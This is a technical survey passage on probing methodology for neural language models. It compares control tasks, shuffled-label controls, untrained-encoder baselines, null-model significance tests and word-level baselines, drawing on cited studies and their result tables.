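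Dividing by the control error can make a probe look good even when its error on the real task is large. When Liétard and colleagues used linear probes to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, 0.372. It also had the largest error on the real task, but its control error was even larger. The same table gives a value of -0.242 for Word2Vec.

Their control also measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's. For the yes-or-no task of predicting whether two countries share a border, they used the difference between task and control accuracy as selectivity. The control accuracies were all close to 0.5, which is chance, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are little more than the task accuracies minus a constant and can't be used to measure how much the probe can memorise.

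### Choosing between probes on one representation

Most of these difficulties disappear when the comparison changes only the probe. Two probes trained on the same vectors, sentences and random labels have the same vocabulary overlap and the same ceiling. If they are about equally accurate on the real task, the one with the lower control accuracy is the better choice, because memorisation is a less plausible explanation of its score. For tagging on ELMo, this favours the linear probe, although its tagging accuracy is 0.1 points lower.

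Selectivity is a sound basis for comparing probes only when their accuracy is equal. On the lowest layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Subramani's probe with a hidden layer had higher selectivity for English inflection than their linear probe (0.248 against 0.199), but much lower accuracy (0.666 against 0.913). It learned both tasks worse than the linear probe did, and its selectivity was higher only because its accuracy was 30 points lower on the random labels and 25 points lower on the real ones.

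Selectivity can't determine which probe to use when the more selective one is clearly less accurate. The bilinear dependency probe that Hewitt and Liang picked had an accuracy of 91.0% and a selectivity of 7.9, while the one they picked with two hidden layers had 92.8% and 3.0. They infer that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees, and accept a multi-layer probe in such cases if the researcher tunes it for selectivity. The extra 1.8 points might instead come from what the multi-layer probe learned itself. Still, memorising words is of limited use for finding their parents, so the inference is reasonable.

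The two probes must also read the same representation. Li and colleagues compared ordinary probes with one that learns a prompt for GPT-2 and uses the frozen model to produce the label. It scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in their study, although their other tests suggested the opposite. A prompted model uses its own layers to recognise each word and recall its label, so its control accuracy partly reflects the network's abilities. Comparing it with a small classifier on one layer's vectors therefore does not compare two probes on the same representation.

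Subtracting the control score may make little difference when the probe stays fixed and the network changes. Wang and colleagues used selectivity to determine when each of twelve properties became decodable during training, relative to another change in the network. When they used the raw score instead, the number of properties in each possible order changed by only one in each model.

A probe can do poorly on the control task and still owe much of its real score to a rule it learned about words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore claims too much when it says that high selectivity indicates that the probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* is more careful. It reports that ELMo's second contextual layer gives higher selectivity but slightly lower tagging accuracy than the first, and concludes that this "merely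 reopens the question" of why the first layer scores higher.

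## Shuffled labels and control tasks for sentences, positions and numbers

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks for words, which recur throughout a corpus, so a probe can do well on these tasks by memorising each word's label. Many newer studies probe for properties of a whole text or of a position in it, and their usual control is to permute the labels across individual examples. Some papers call this a control task too, but memorising the shuffled training labels doesn't help a probe on held-out examples.

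### Why shuffled labels bring accuracy down to chance

Statisticians have long used such randomisation tests, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on randomly labelled images from ten categories. One network, Inception, still got 100% of the training labels right, because it could store a label for each image. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels with the same settings.

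To see why the two controls differ, suppose "bank" occurs 80 times in the training set and 20 times in the test set, and the possible labels are A and B. In a word-type control, one coin toss decides the label of all 100 occurrences. If the label is A, the probe is trained on 80 occurrences labeled A, predicts A for the 20 in the test set and gets them all right.

In a shuffled-label control, each occurrence gets its label from its own coin toss. A powerful probe may memorize all 80 training labels by using the context to tell the occurrences apart. But the 20 test labels come from new tosses, so the probe has a one-half chance of getting each one right and averages 10 correct.

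The same holds for any probe and any number of labels. Let $q_k$ be the share of test examples for which the probe answers $k$, and $p_k$ the probability of label $k$. Because the test labels are independent of the training labels and of the vectors,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_k q_k\,p_k.$$

With $K$ equally common labels, this is $1/K$ whatever the probe does. With unequal labels it can be as high as the majority-class baseline, so a shuffled-label accuracy of 80% is no cause for alarm if 80% of the labels are the same. (Permuting a fixed set of labels makes the test labels very slightly dependent on the training labels, but in a large dataset this hardly matters.)

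Hewitt and Liang say their own tasks have a strong structure unrelated to language, unlike those of Zhang and colleagues, which have no structure. With shuffled labels, memorisation raises only the training accuracy. Held-out accuracy is at chance for a linear probe and for one with a million weights.

Recent papers often blur this distinction. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes training probes on randomised labels or randomised vectors as control tasks. *Cosine Misleads* gives each question in a visual benchmark one random answer from A to D, cites Hewitt and Liang, and attributes any above-chance accuracy on the random answers to the probe's capacity. If each question occurs only once and the test questions are new to the probe, capacity cannot raise accuracy above chance. Control accuracy would then be about 25%, and the paper's threshold of 25 points of selectivity would only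 require the probe to get more than half the answers right on the real task.

### What a chance-level score rules out

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used shuffled labels in a study of retrieval-augmented models, which receive documents along with a question. Their probe reads the vector of the last prompt token and predicts whether the five documents are sufficient to answer the question, insufficient or contradictory. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across 16 models. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 0.332 ± 0.013 over the 13 models they list, close to the 0.333 expected by chance with three equally common labels. Guessing on their 1,435 test cases has a standard error of about 0.012, so the spread is also about what guessing would produce.

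A score well above chance would have suggested a fault in the experiment. For instance, if the training set had included test examples, a flexible probe could have memorised their shuffled labels and scored well. This check works only if the researcher shuffles all the labels before running the whole experiment. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and tests the probe against the real ones. A test example included in that training set by mistake would have a random label in training and its real label in testing, so the control score could stay at chance despite the leak.

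Neither version detects memorisation across repeated units. If the same sentence occurs in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise its real label, but shuffling gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the control's accuracy falls to chance. The same happens with the 100 occurrences of "bank". A probe could therefore get its entire real score by memorising a label for each word and still pass the shuffled-label check.

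The probe's score could also come from a misleading cue. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was between 0.71 and 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The paper concludes that the probe is "reading the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states".

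The control doesn't support the second half of that claim. If certain drug names made questions hard, a probe could score well by recognising those names, and shuffling would remove this shortcut along with any genuine signal.

Zare (2026) reports in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* that probes on five encoders of brain recordings identified which dataset a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to around 0.5 with shuffled labels. The datasets were therefore distinguishable, but they differ in equipment, processing and patients all at once, and Zare does not claim to know which of these differences the probes detected. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also uses shuffled labels only to check whether labels and representations are associated. It tests for surface cues with a separate predictor that sees only the text.

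Anyone who reports the best score across many layers with real labels should compare it with the best score across the same layers with shuffled labels. In the medical study, the shuffled score averaged slightly below 0.5 over all layers, but the best layer for each model averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the questions, and one reached 0.622.

### Choosing the unit

To test for memorisation or a shortcut, a researcher has to randomise labels over the unit that the probe could exploit. A probe can exploit a unit only if the unit recurs in the test set, the vectors reveal it, and the real labels are unevenly distributed over it. The result of the test can differ between units, even for the same probe and vectors.

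Whole sentences rarely recur, so giving each sentence its own random label is equivalent to shuffling the labels. A control task can instead assign random labels to something that recurs across sentences, such as a part of the sentence, its topic or its template. Suppose a dataset of true and false statements uses 50 templates, some of which produce mostly true statements. If a control task gave each template one random label, held-out accuracy would measure how well the probe can recognise templates and memorise their labels.

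The same construction would be pointless for the questions in Huq and colleagues' dataset. Each question occurs three times, once with each label, so recognising the question doesn't help to predict its label. Huq and colleagues also keep all three versions on the same side of the split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also uses its split to handle a repeated unit, by leaving entire types of scenario out of the training data.

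Another approach is to leave a suspected shortcut in place and shuffle labels only among examples that share it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this with probes that predict a token's category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. A probe might exploit differences between categories in how often their words occur or are capitalised. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among tokens that fall in the same coarse bins for frequency, length, vector norm and several aspects of spelling. A control probe can still use these features, and its score shows how well they predict the category.

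The paper runs 20 such shuffles for each category. If $b$ of $N$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the permutation p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N},$$

so even a probe that beats all 20 gets only $1/21$, or about 0.048. The 200 shuffles in *From Behavior to Mechanism* allowed a value of about 0.005.

Shuffling labels in larger units can also leave a shortcut in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses tasks with a label at every position in a sequence, and its control swaps whole label series between sequences. The label at position 7 still comes from position 7 of some sequence, so a probe can learn which labels are common there. Control probes did no better than these frequencies allow, scoring about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18 on three tasks, while the real probes scored 0.94 or more. The paper calls the gap between the two accuracies selectivity and cites Hewitt and Liang, but its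 control has no fixed label for the probe to memorise, only the label frequencies at each position.

### Two controls for positions in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both approaches on the same probes. They had two language models solve questions from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the hidden state for each token of the written reasoning. They then prompted each model to answer the same question directly, and replaced its last hidden state with a saved one. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the saved state.

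States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a state's position and predicting the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used different questions for training and test, but the same positions recur in every chain.

Their origin control gives all states at a position the same random label and preserves the overall share of recovering states. It is a word-type control with positions in place of words, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Each position keeps its exact success rate, so a probe can still benefit from knowing the position, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the state.

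| Mean AUROC (selectivity) | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.599 (0.197) |
| Within-position control | 0.552 (0.284) | 0.532 (0.263) |

The within-position result shows that the probes do more than predict the success rate of each position. A probe that predicted only that rate would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels, but the real score was higher for all 50 combinations of task and model. Shuffling labels across all states would have given a score of about 0.5 and hidden the small contribution of position. For LLaMA, the gap between the real and shuffled scores would have been 0.336 instead of 0.284.

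The origin control shows that the probes could not have reached their scores by memorising an arbitrary label for each position, though they can partly recognise positions. It is a poor estimate of how much position contributed to the real score, because it gives every state at a position the same label and changes labels arbitrarily from one position to the next. The real labels vary within a position, and real success rates may change gradually between positions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these differences reversed the order of the controls. LLaMA's probe scored about 0.55 on the origin control and 0.57 on the within-position control.

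Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested probes on tasks other than the ones used to train them. They left out the origin control in these tests because each task has its own random position labels, so a probe has no rule to carry over from one task to another. The control would have been no more informative than shuffled labels.

The probes may be detecting easy questions, and neither control rules this out. If nearly every state from an easy question recovers the answer, a probe can do well by recognising signs of easiness, even on questions it has never seen. Shuffling within positions spreads those successes over other questions, so the control probe loses this advantage. To test whether a probe can distinguish the states within one chain, a researcher would have to shuffle the labels among the states of each question. The states in a chain seem to differ. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned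 LLaMA's direct-answer state towards the average of a question's recovering states, accuracy was 80%, compared with 9% when they used the failed states. But those directions were specific to each question, so we can't infer from this result how much of the shared probe's score comes from differences between questions.

### Permuted targets for numbers

Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates of cities for their control, so the vector for Paris might be paired with the location of Lima. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on Word2Vec vectors, had an average error of 2,612 kilometres with the real coordinates and 7,825 kilometres with the shuffled ones. Each city has only one pair of coordinates, so memorising the shuffled pairs would not help the probe with new cities.

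Unlike chance accuracy, the permuted error depends on the probe, because a flexible probe can fit the noise in its training data and do worse than a constant guess. On city vectors from the smaller BERT, the permuted error was 8,057 kilometres for a probe with a hidden layer and 6,920 for a linear one. The linear probe was also more accurate on the real coordinates, with an error of 3,780 kilometres against 4,195, but the hidden-layer probe had the larger error reduction because its permuted error was so high. Reporting the error of a constant guess as well would make such cases easy to spot.

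The data also contains far more cities than countries, so a probe can learn roughly where a country is from some of its cities and apply this to others. In all six models, cities in the same country had more similar vectors on average than cities in different countries, which suggests that the country is at least partly recognisable from a city's vector. Permuting the labels of individual cities destroys the link between country and location, along with any other regularity in the labels.

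A country-level control would move all of a country's cities together to another country's location. If the probe still placed held-out cities fairly well, recognising the country and memorising its location might explain much of its real score. Shuffling coordinates only among cities of the same country would test whether the vectors contain anything more precise than the country's location. The Word2Vec probe would probably do about as well on that control as on the real task, since its average error of 2,612 kilometres is larger than most countries.

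## Untrained encoders as a baseline

An untrained encoder baseline keeps the sentences, labels and probe the same but replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers. Control tasks and shuffled labels instead keep the network the same and change what the probe has to learn. The difference between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained encoders shows how much training added. It is often small, because a random network already preserves much of the information a probe needs.

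### Why random networks support good probes

An untrained encoder first gives each word type a random vector. These vectors contain nothing about meaning or grammar, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "of". But each word's vector is different, so a probe can recognise the word and learn its usual tag. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained a probe on the random word vectors of an untrained network that got 90.2% of part-of-speech tags right. A table of each word's most frequent tag scored 89.9%.

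Random layers mostly preserve the differences between vectors. Suppose a layer multiplies a word vector $e$, which has $d$ numbers, by a random matrix $W$ with $D$ rows, whose entries are independent and uniform between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each entry has variance $1/(3d)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert We \rVert^2 = \frac{D}{3d}\,\lVert e \rVert^2.$$

The same equation holds for the difference between two word vectors. The layer therefore scales all distances by about the same factor. With $D = 4096$, a squared distance typically deviates from its expected value by about 2%. One of the random encoders in *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) is built from this kind of matrix.

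Multiplying a vector $e$ by a matrix $W$ doesn't let a linear probe compute anything new, because any linear function of $We$ is also a linear function of $e$. But most layers also contain a nonlinear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Wieting and Kiela cite a theorem by Cover that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a high-dimensional space. This is also a plausible reason random layers helped Alain and Bengio's probes recognise handwritten digits.

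Random networks mix in the neighbouring words too. In its simplest form, a recurrent network computes

$$h_i = g(W e_i + U h_{i-1} + b),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function. The previous state $h_{i-1}$ depends on the earlier words, so $h_i$ is a random but fixed function of the current word and the words before it. A second network that reads from right to left adds the words after it. In a transformer, attention does the mixing. If its weights are small and random, every position attends almost equally to all the positions it can see, and adds roughly their average to its own vector.

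In a random recurrent network, "walk" has one vector after "they" and another after "a". A probe trained on enough examples of both can learn that the first is a verb and the second a noun, even though the network has never been trained on any text. Reservoir computing uses the same arrangement: engineers leave a random recurrent network fixed and train only a read-out on its states. Zhang and Bowman point out that probing an untrained recurrent network follows this tradition, which has produced systems for speech recognition and time-series prediction.

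### An untrained network on two tagging tasks

Zhang and Bowman compared training tasks to see which teaches a network the most syntax. They trained LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo, on up to 63 million sentences. The tasks were translation, language modelling, reproducing the input sentence, and skip-thought (predicting the next sentence). Their baseline was an untrained LSTM with weights drawn uniformly between -0.1 and 0.1.

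Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank or 1,327 CCG supertags. A supertag specifies how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance that a verb takes a noun phrase on each side, so it depends more on context than a part-of-speech tag does. They repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the best contextual layer.

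| Task | Share of probe's training data | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network was about 3 points behind the best trained one on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. The best trained network was a pair of language models, one for each reading direction. On supertags, it beat the most-frequent-tag table by 21.5 points, and the untrained network beat the table by 13.8.

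The untrained network even did better on supertags than a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, which scored 84.9%. For this probe, then, access to the words on the right helped slightly more than training did.

Untrained encoders also help explain differences between layers. Earlier work on translation models had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in their untrained network, where probes scored about 94% on the first layer and 90% on the second. They suggest that it comes from the architecture rather than the training task. Researchers therefore need an untrained score for every layer before attributing such a pattern to training.

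With 1% of the probe's data, the untrained network fell below the most-frequent-tag table on both tasks, while the best trained network lost only 2 points on part of speech and 9 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the probe memorising combinations of neighbouring words together with their tags, which takes many examples. The full data may contain "they walk" often enough for the probe to learn the tag of "walk", but few combinations appear more than once in a few hundred sentences. Mixing in neighbouring words can even lower accuracy, because it makes the vectors of the same word vary from sentence to sentence. For part of speech, the untrained network's first contextual layer scored 74.5% with 1% of the data, while its random word vectors scored 79%.

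Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training the probe to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained network did better on this task than every trained one. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from making the neighbouring words easier to identify. Zhang and Bowman conclude that these networks capture syntactic features beyond word identity. This is reasonable, although a probe on a trained network may still get part of its score by memorising.

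The 3-point gap also depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's probes of the same size memorised random tags well, so this one has enough capacity to make good use of a random network's representations. A linear probe or a smaller training set would probably have widened the gap.

### Which weights to randomise

"Untrained" can refer to several different networks, and the choice determines what the comparison can test.

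| Random weights | Trained weights | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Whether training any part of the network improves the probe |
| All contextual layers | Token embeddings | Whether training the contextual layers adds to what the embeddings provide |
| One layer or block | Everything else | Whether the learned weights of that block matter |

Zhang and Bowman randomised the whole network, including the word embeddings. This is the easiest baseline to beat, since trained embeddings alone can help a probe. If the vectors of "dog" and "cat" are similar, a probe that has learned the tag of one can apply it to the other. A large gap between a trained network and a fully random one may therefore come entirely from similarities between embeddings rather than from the layers above.

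Keeping the trained embeddings removes that possibility. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, included encoders of this kind in a study of sentence vectors. Their random networks applied random projections to word embeddings already trained on other text. Zhang and Bowman report that these encoders outperformed many trained ones on several probing tasks, including identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains.

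Wieting and Kiela compared random encoders over trained embeddings with two well-known trained sentence encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent was trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled as contradictory, neutral or entailing. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict the sentences surrounding a given sentence. On ten tasks, such as recognising sentiment and paraphrases, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought.

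These averages somewhat favor the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela took the best of three for each task and SkipThought used older word embeddings. The results on Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks are more informative, since they show where training matters. The random projection ignores word order. The echo state network is a random recurrent network designed so that older words fade from its state.

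| Probing task (accuracy) | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word the sentence contains | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
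| Whether one word is out of place | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

Tense is easy for the random encoders because the word embeddings already contain it. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of their test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore predict tense well even if the encoder doesn't single out the main verb. On the last three tasks, the random projection scored at or close to chance, which is 50%. The random recurrent networks did better at detecting swapped words and clauses, so some sensitivity to word order needs no training. None of the random encoders could detect the word out of place, and the trained ones were only slightly better.

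The size of the random encoder also matters. Averaging the 300-dimensional word embeddings gave 81.5% accuracy at classifying questions by type, while a random projection to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size. Otherwise the trained encoder may look better only because its probe has more input dimensions.

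*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a different design to test whether models can identify who did what to whom. Its baseline trains the token embeddings and the read-out on the task but keeps the transformer blocks random. Its frozen-model probe trains the same parts over pretrained blocks, so the two versions have equal capacity and differ only in whether the blocks are pretrained. But the baseline's embeddings have learned from the task's labels, so its score doesn't show how much information about the task pretrained embeddings contain.

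Researchers also have to choose how to draw the random weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained input embeddings and varies the standard deviation of the random weights in the blocks, for which the usual default is 0.02. In one version, the factors that rescale each normalised vector stay at 1, while in the other they are random too, so at the default setting they are close to zero and shrink the vectors drastically. A probe could easily score differently on these two networks, even though both are untrained.

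Randomising a single block is the most targeted comparison but the hardest to interpret, because the trained blocks after it receive vectors unlike any they received in training. If a probe on a later layer gets worse, the random block may have removed the property or disrupted the later blocks' computation. Probing directly after the random block avoids this problem.

### Edge-probing datasets and memorised labels

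Probes on random encoders can also score well because of the test data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their vectors alone. In most of the datasets, many test items also occur in the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted the test items that a probe could label correctly by memorising, removed them, and tested the same probes on the rest. They compared BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with fully random versions of each.

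Ray Choudhury and Kalra classed 97.1% of the test items for Penn Treebank tags as solvable by memorising. Without those items, a linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT and 24.8% on random BERT. The drops they report imply scores of about 97% and 66% on the full test set, so filtering nearly doubled the gap. Filtering reduced accuracy more for the random encoder than for the trained one on 11 of the 17 datasets. They conclude that biased datasets largely explain why trained and random encoders often have similar scores, and that ordinary probes can distinguish the two once the bias is removed. They therefore doubt that researchers need measures such as description length to do so.

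Part of this result follows from how they selected the test items. They describe the removed items as ones that occur in the training data with only one label. A most-frequent-tag table would get nearly all of those right, so it should score about 97%, but Zhang and Bowman's table scored only 89.9% on the same corpus. The removed 97.1% therefore probably also covers words that had several tags in training, including the correct one. If so, the remaining items are words that never had the correct tag in training, and a probe that only memorises must get them wrong.

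The drop is still good evidence that probes on random encoders rely heavily on memorisation. It is weaker evidence about what the trained encoders learned, because BERT's advantage on unfamiliar words could come from its embeddings. A baseline with trained embeddings and random transformer blocks would have tested this.

Memorised items also don't explain every result. In a dataset about relations between nouns, only 3.4% of the test items were solvable by memorising, and BERT scored about 33 points higher than its random version with or without them. On predicting whether one word in the Penn Treebank depends on another, BERT was only about 1 point ahead with a linear probe, even after the memorisable items were removed, and random RoBERTa was slightly ahead of trained RoBERTa. When the probe had a hidden layer, BERT's lead was almost 7 points. The linear probe received the average of the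 two words' vectors, which may be too little for it to detect how they relate.

### Testing against many random networks

Most studies use one or two random networks, so readers can't tell how much the baseline would vary with other random weights. For example, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches language models for single dimensions that track a feature of the tokens. Across three models, it reports scores of 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones, where chance is 0.50. It attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings, which random projections preserve. The random scores come from a single seed, which probably doesn't matter for differences this large but could for a difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

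*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test that uses many random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. By analogy, the paper recommends running each interpretability method on null models, which are built to lack the mechanism the method is supposed to find.

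For a probe, the test works as follows.

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score.
2. Create $B$ random versions of the network, and train and score a new probe on each.
3. Count the random versions that score at least as high as the real network, and call this number $k$.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

The formula is the same as for shuffled labels, but the comparison is now between networks. With $B = 100$, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. If 3 of the 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04. The test does not require retraining the language model, so it is practical even for large models.

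A low p-value means that a probe would rarely do this well on a random network. It doesn't show whether training gave the network a representation of the property or only made useful words easier to find. The paper goes slightly too far in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain once the null models are fully random, because up to one random network in 20 would still pass at a threshold of 0.05.

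Some of the null models it lists also don't suit every method. For example, a linear probe can undo a random rotation of the representations by rotating its weights, so its score would stay the same and $p$ would be 1 regardless of what the network had learned. Rotation is more useful for methods that examine individual dimensions, such as the search in *The Signs Were Always There*.

The paper applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For part-of-speech tagging, it trained a probe on each layer of BERT using 500 sentences. Only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The test measures only what training added, so the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the token embeddings and survives random layers.

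In the place-name task, a linear probe predicts latitude and longitude from the representations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. For the baseline, the paper randomised the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings already had an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. Probes on the final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the random networks.

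That number is large partly because the 100 random networks had very similar scores, and the paper describes the improvement over them as slight. The random blocks also damaged the information in the embeddings. The trained blocks therefore have to score above the embeddings' 0.45, not just the random networks' 0.38, to show that they add geographical information. A score between those values would mean only that trained blocks preserve the embeddings' information better than random ones do.

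### Absence or low power on sentiment

The third task was to predict whether a film review was positive or negative, using a linear probe trained on the average of BERT's token vectors for each of 1,000 IMDb reviews. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At a significance threshold of 0.05, this means that for each layer at least 5 of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one.

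This result could mean that training gave BERT nothing useful for recognising sentiment, or that the test had too little power to detect an advantage. The sample size supports the second explanation. With 1,000 reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so sampling error could hide an advantage of that size. Wieting and Kiela's results suggest that real advantages can be this small, since InferSent beat their best random encoder by 1.6 and 0.5 points on two sets of film reviews.

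The probe also had little data for its size. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and ten-fold cross-validation left 900 reviews to train each probe. By Cover's theorem, a linear function can fit almost any labelling of 900 points in 768 dimensions. Unless regularisation prevented it, the probe could have fitted its training data perfectly on any of the networks, including the random ones, without learning a rule that applied to new reviews.

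The embeddings are another reason to suspect that the test had low power. A probe that has learned that "awful" indicates a bad review can also classify "dreadful" correctly if the two words have similar vectors. This should give trained BERT an advantage over a fully random network even if its contextual layers contribute nothing, but the test didn't detect that advantage either. The effect sizes relative to the random networks also rose in the later layers, which is consistent with a small but real advantage.

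Low power is therefore the more likely explanation, although the experiment provides no evidence that BERT learned sentiment. A larger set of reviews would help to decide between the two explanations, especially with a confidence interval for the difference between trained and random networks. A narrow interval around zero would be evidence that any difference is small.

### Truth probes on a randomised Llama

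The untrained baseline can be close to chance when a task's label is hard to infer from the words. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to, using statements from *Truth is Universal* (2024). They took the last token's vector at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, trained the probes on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. They then repeated this with random weights in the model.

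| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Multi-layer probe | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Suppose the dataset contained these four statements:

- The trout is a fish. (true)
- The sparrow is a bird. (true)
- The trout is a bird. (false)
- The sparrow is a fish. (false)

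Each animal and each class appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single word indicates the label. A probe that gives each word a score and adds them up can't score both true statements above both false ones either, because the two pairs contain the same words and so have the same combined score.

A random network can mix "trout" and "fish" into one vector, and a probe could memorise that this combination is true. But that doesn't help it with "the heron is a bird" if "heron" wasn't in its training data. The wording doesn't show whether the statement is true, and in a fully random network the vector for "heron" is no more similar to "sparrow" than to "trout". The probe would have to learn that herons are birds from its own training labels, whereas a trained language model may have learned it from text. In a sentiment task, by contrast, a probe can learn from its labels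 that "awful" indicates a negative review, and the same word will appear in other reviews.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction comes from pretraining and that these probes can't construct it on their own. The experiment supports this for one dataset, since probes trained with the same labels on a random network of the same size found almost no signal. It doesn't establish that the trained model represents truth itself. "Trout" and "fish" often occur together in text, so the probe may be detecting that the last word was expected. A random network also lacks those associations, so comparing the trained model with it can't separate the two explanations.

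The result also does not show where in the model the useful information arises. Trained embeddings for "trout" and "fish" are probably more similar than those for "trout" and "bird". Random layers with a nonlinear step might turn this similarity into something a probe can use. Repeating the experiment with random blocks over Llama's trained embeddings would show how much of the gap between 0.58 and 1.0 depends on the trained blocks.

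## Baselines from words alone and from the input layer

A word-level baseline tests whether a probe needs the context that an encoder computes. It gives the probe one fixed label or vector for each word it classifies, without the rest of the sentence. If the probe does clearly better on the encoder's contextual layers, those layers supplied information that the words alone did not. The encoder may not have learned to supply it, since layers with random weights also pass on information about neighbouring words.

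Researchers use several such baselines, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it has to go on | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | The label each word type had most often in the probe's training data | The probe does more than look up words it has seen |
| Static word vectors, such as GloVe or fastText | One fixed vector per word type, based on which words occur together in a large corpus | The encoder offers more than general word associations |
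| Input-layer baseline | The encoder's own token embeddings | The contextual layers add to what they receive |
| Word vectors with a small window | The vectors of the word and of one or two neighbours on each side | The encoder supplies more than the nearest words do |

The order of the two middle rows depends on the property. GloVe vectors did worse than ELMo's input layer on grammar, but with a hidden-layer probe, Word2Vec, another static method, did better than even BERT's contextual vectors at locating cities.

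### Lookup tables and word vectors

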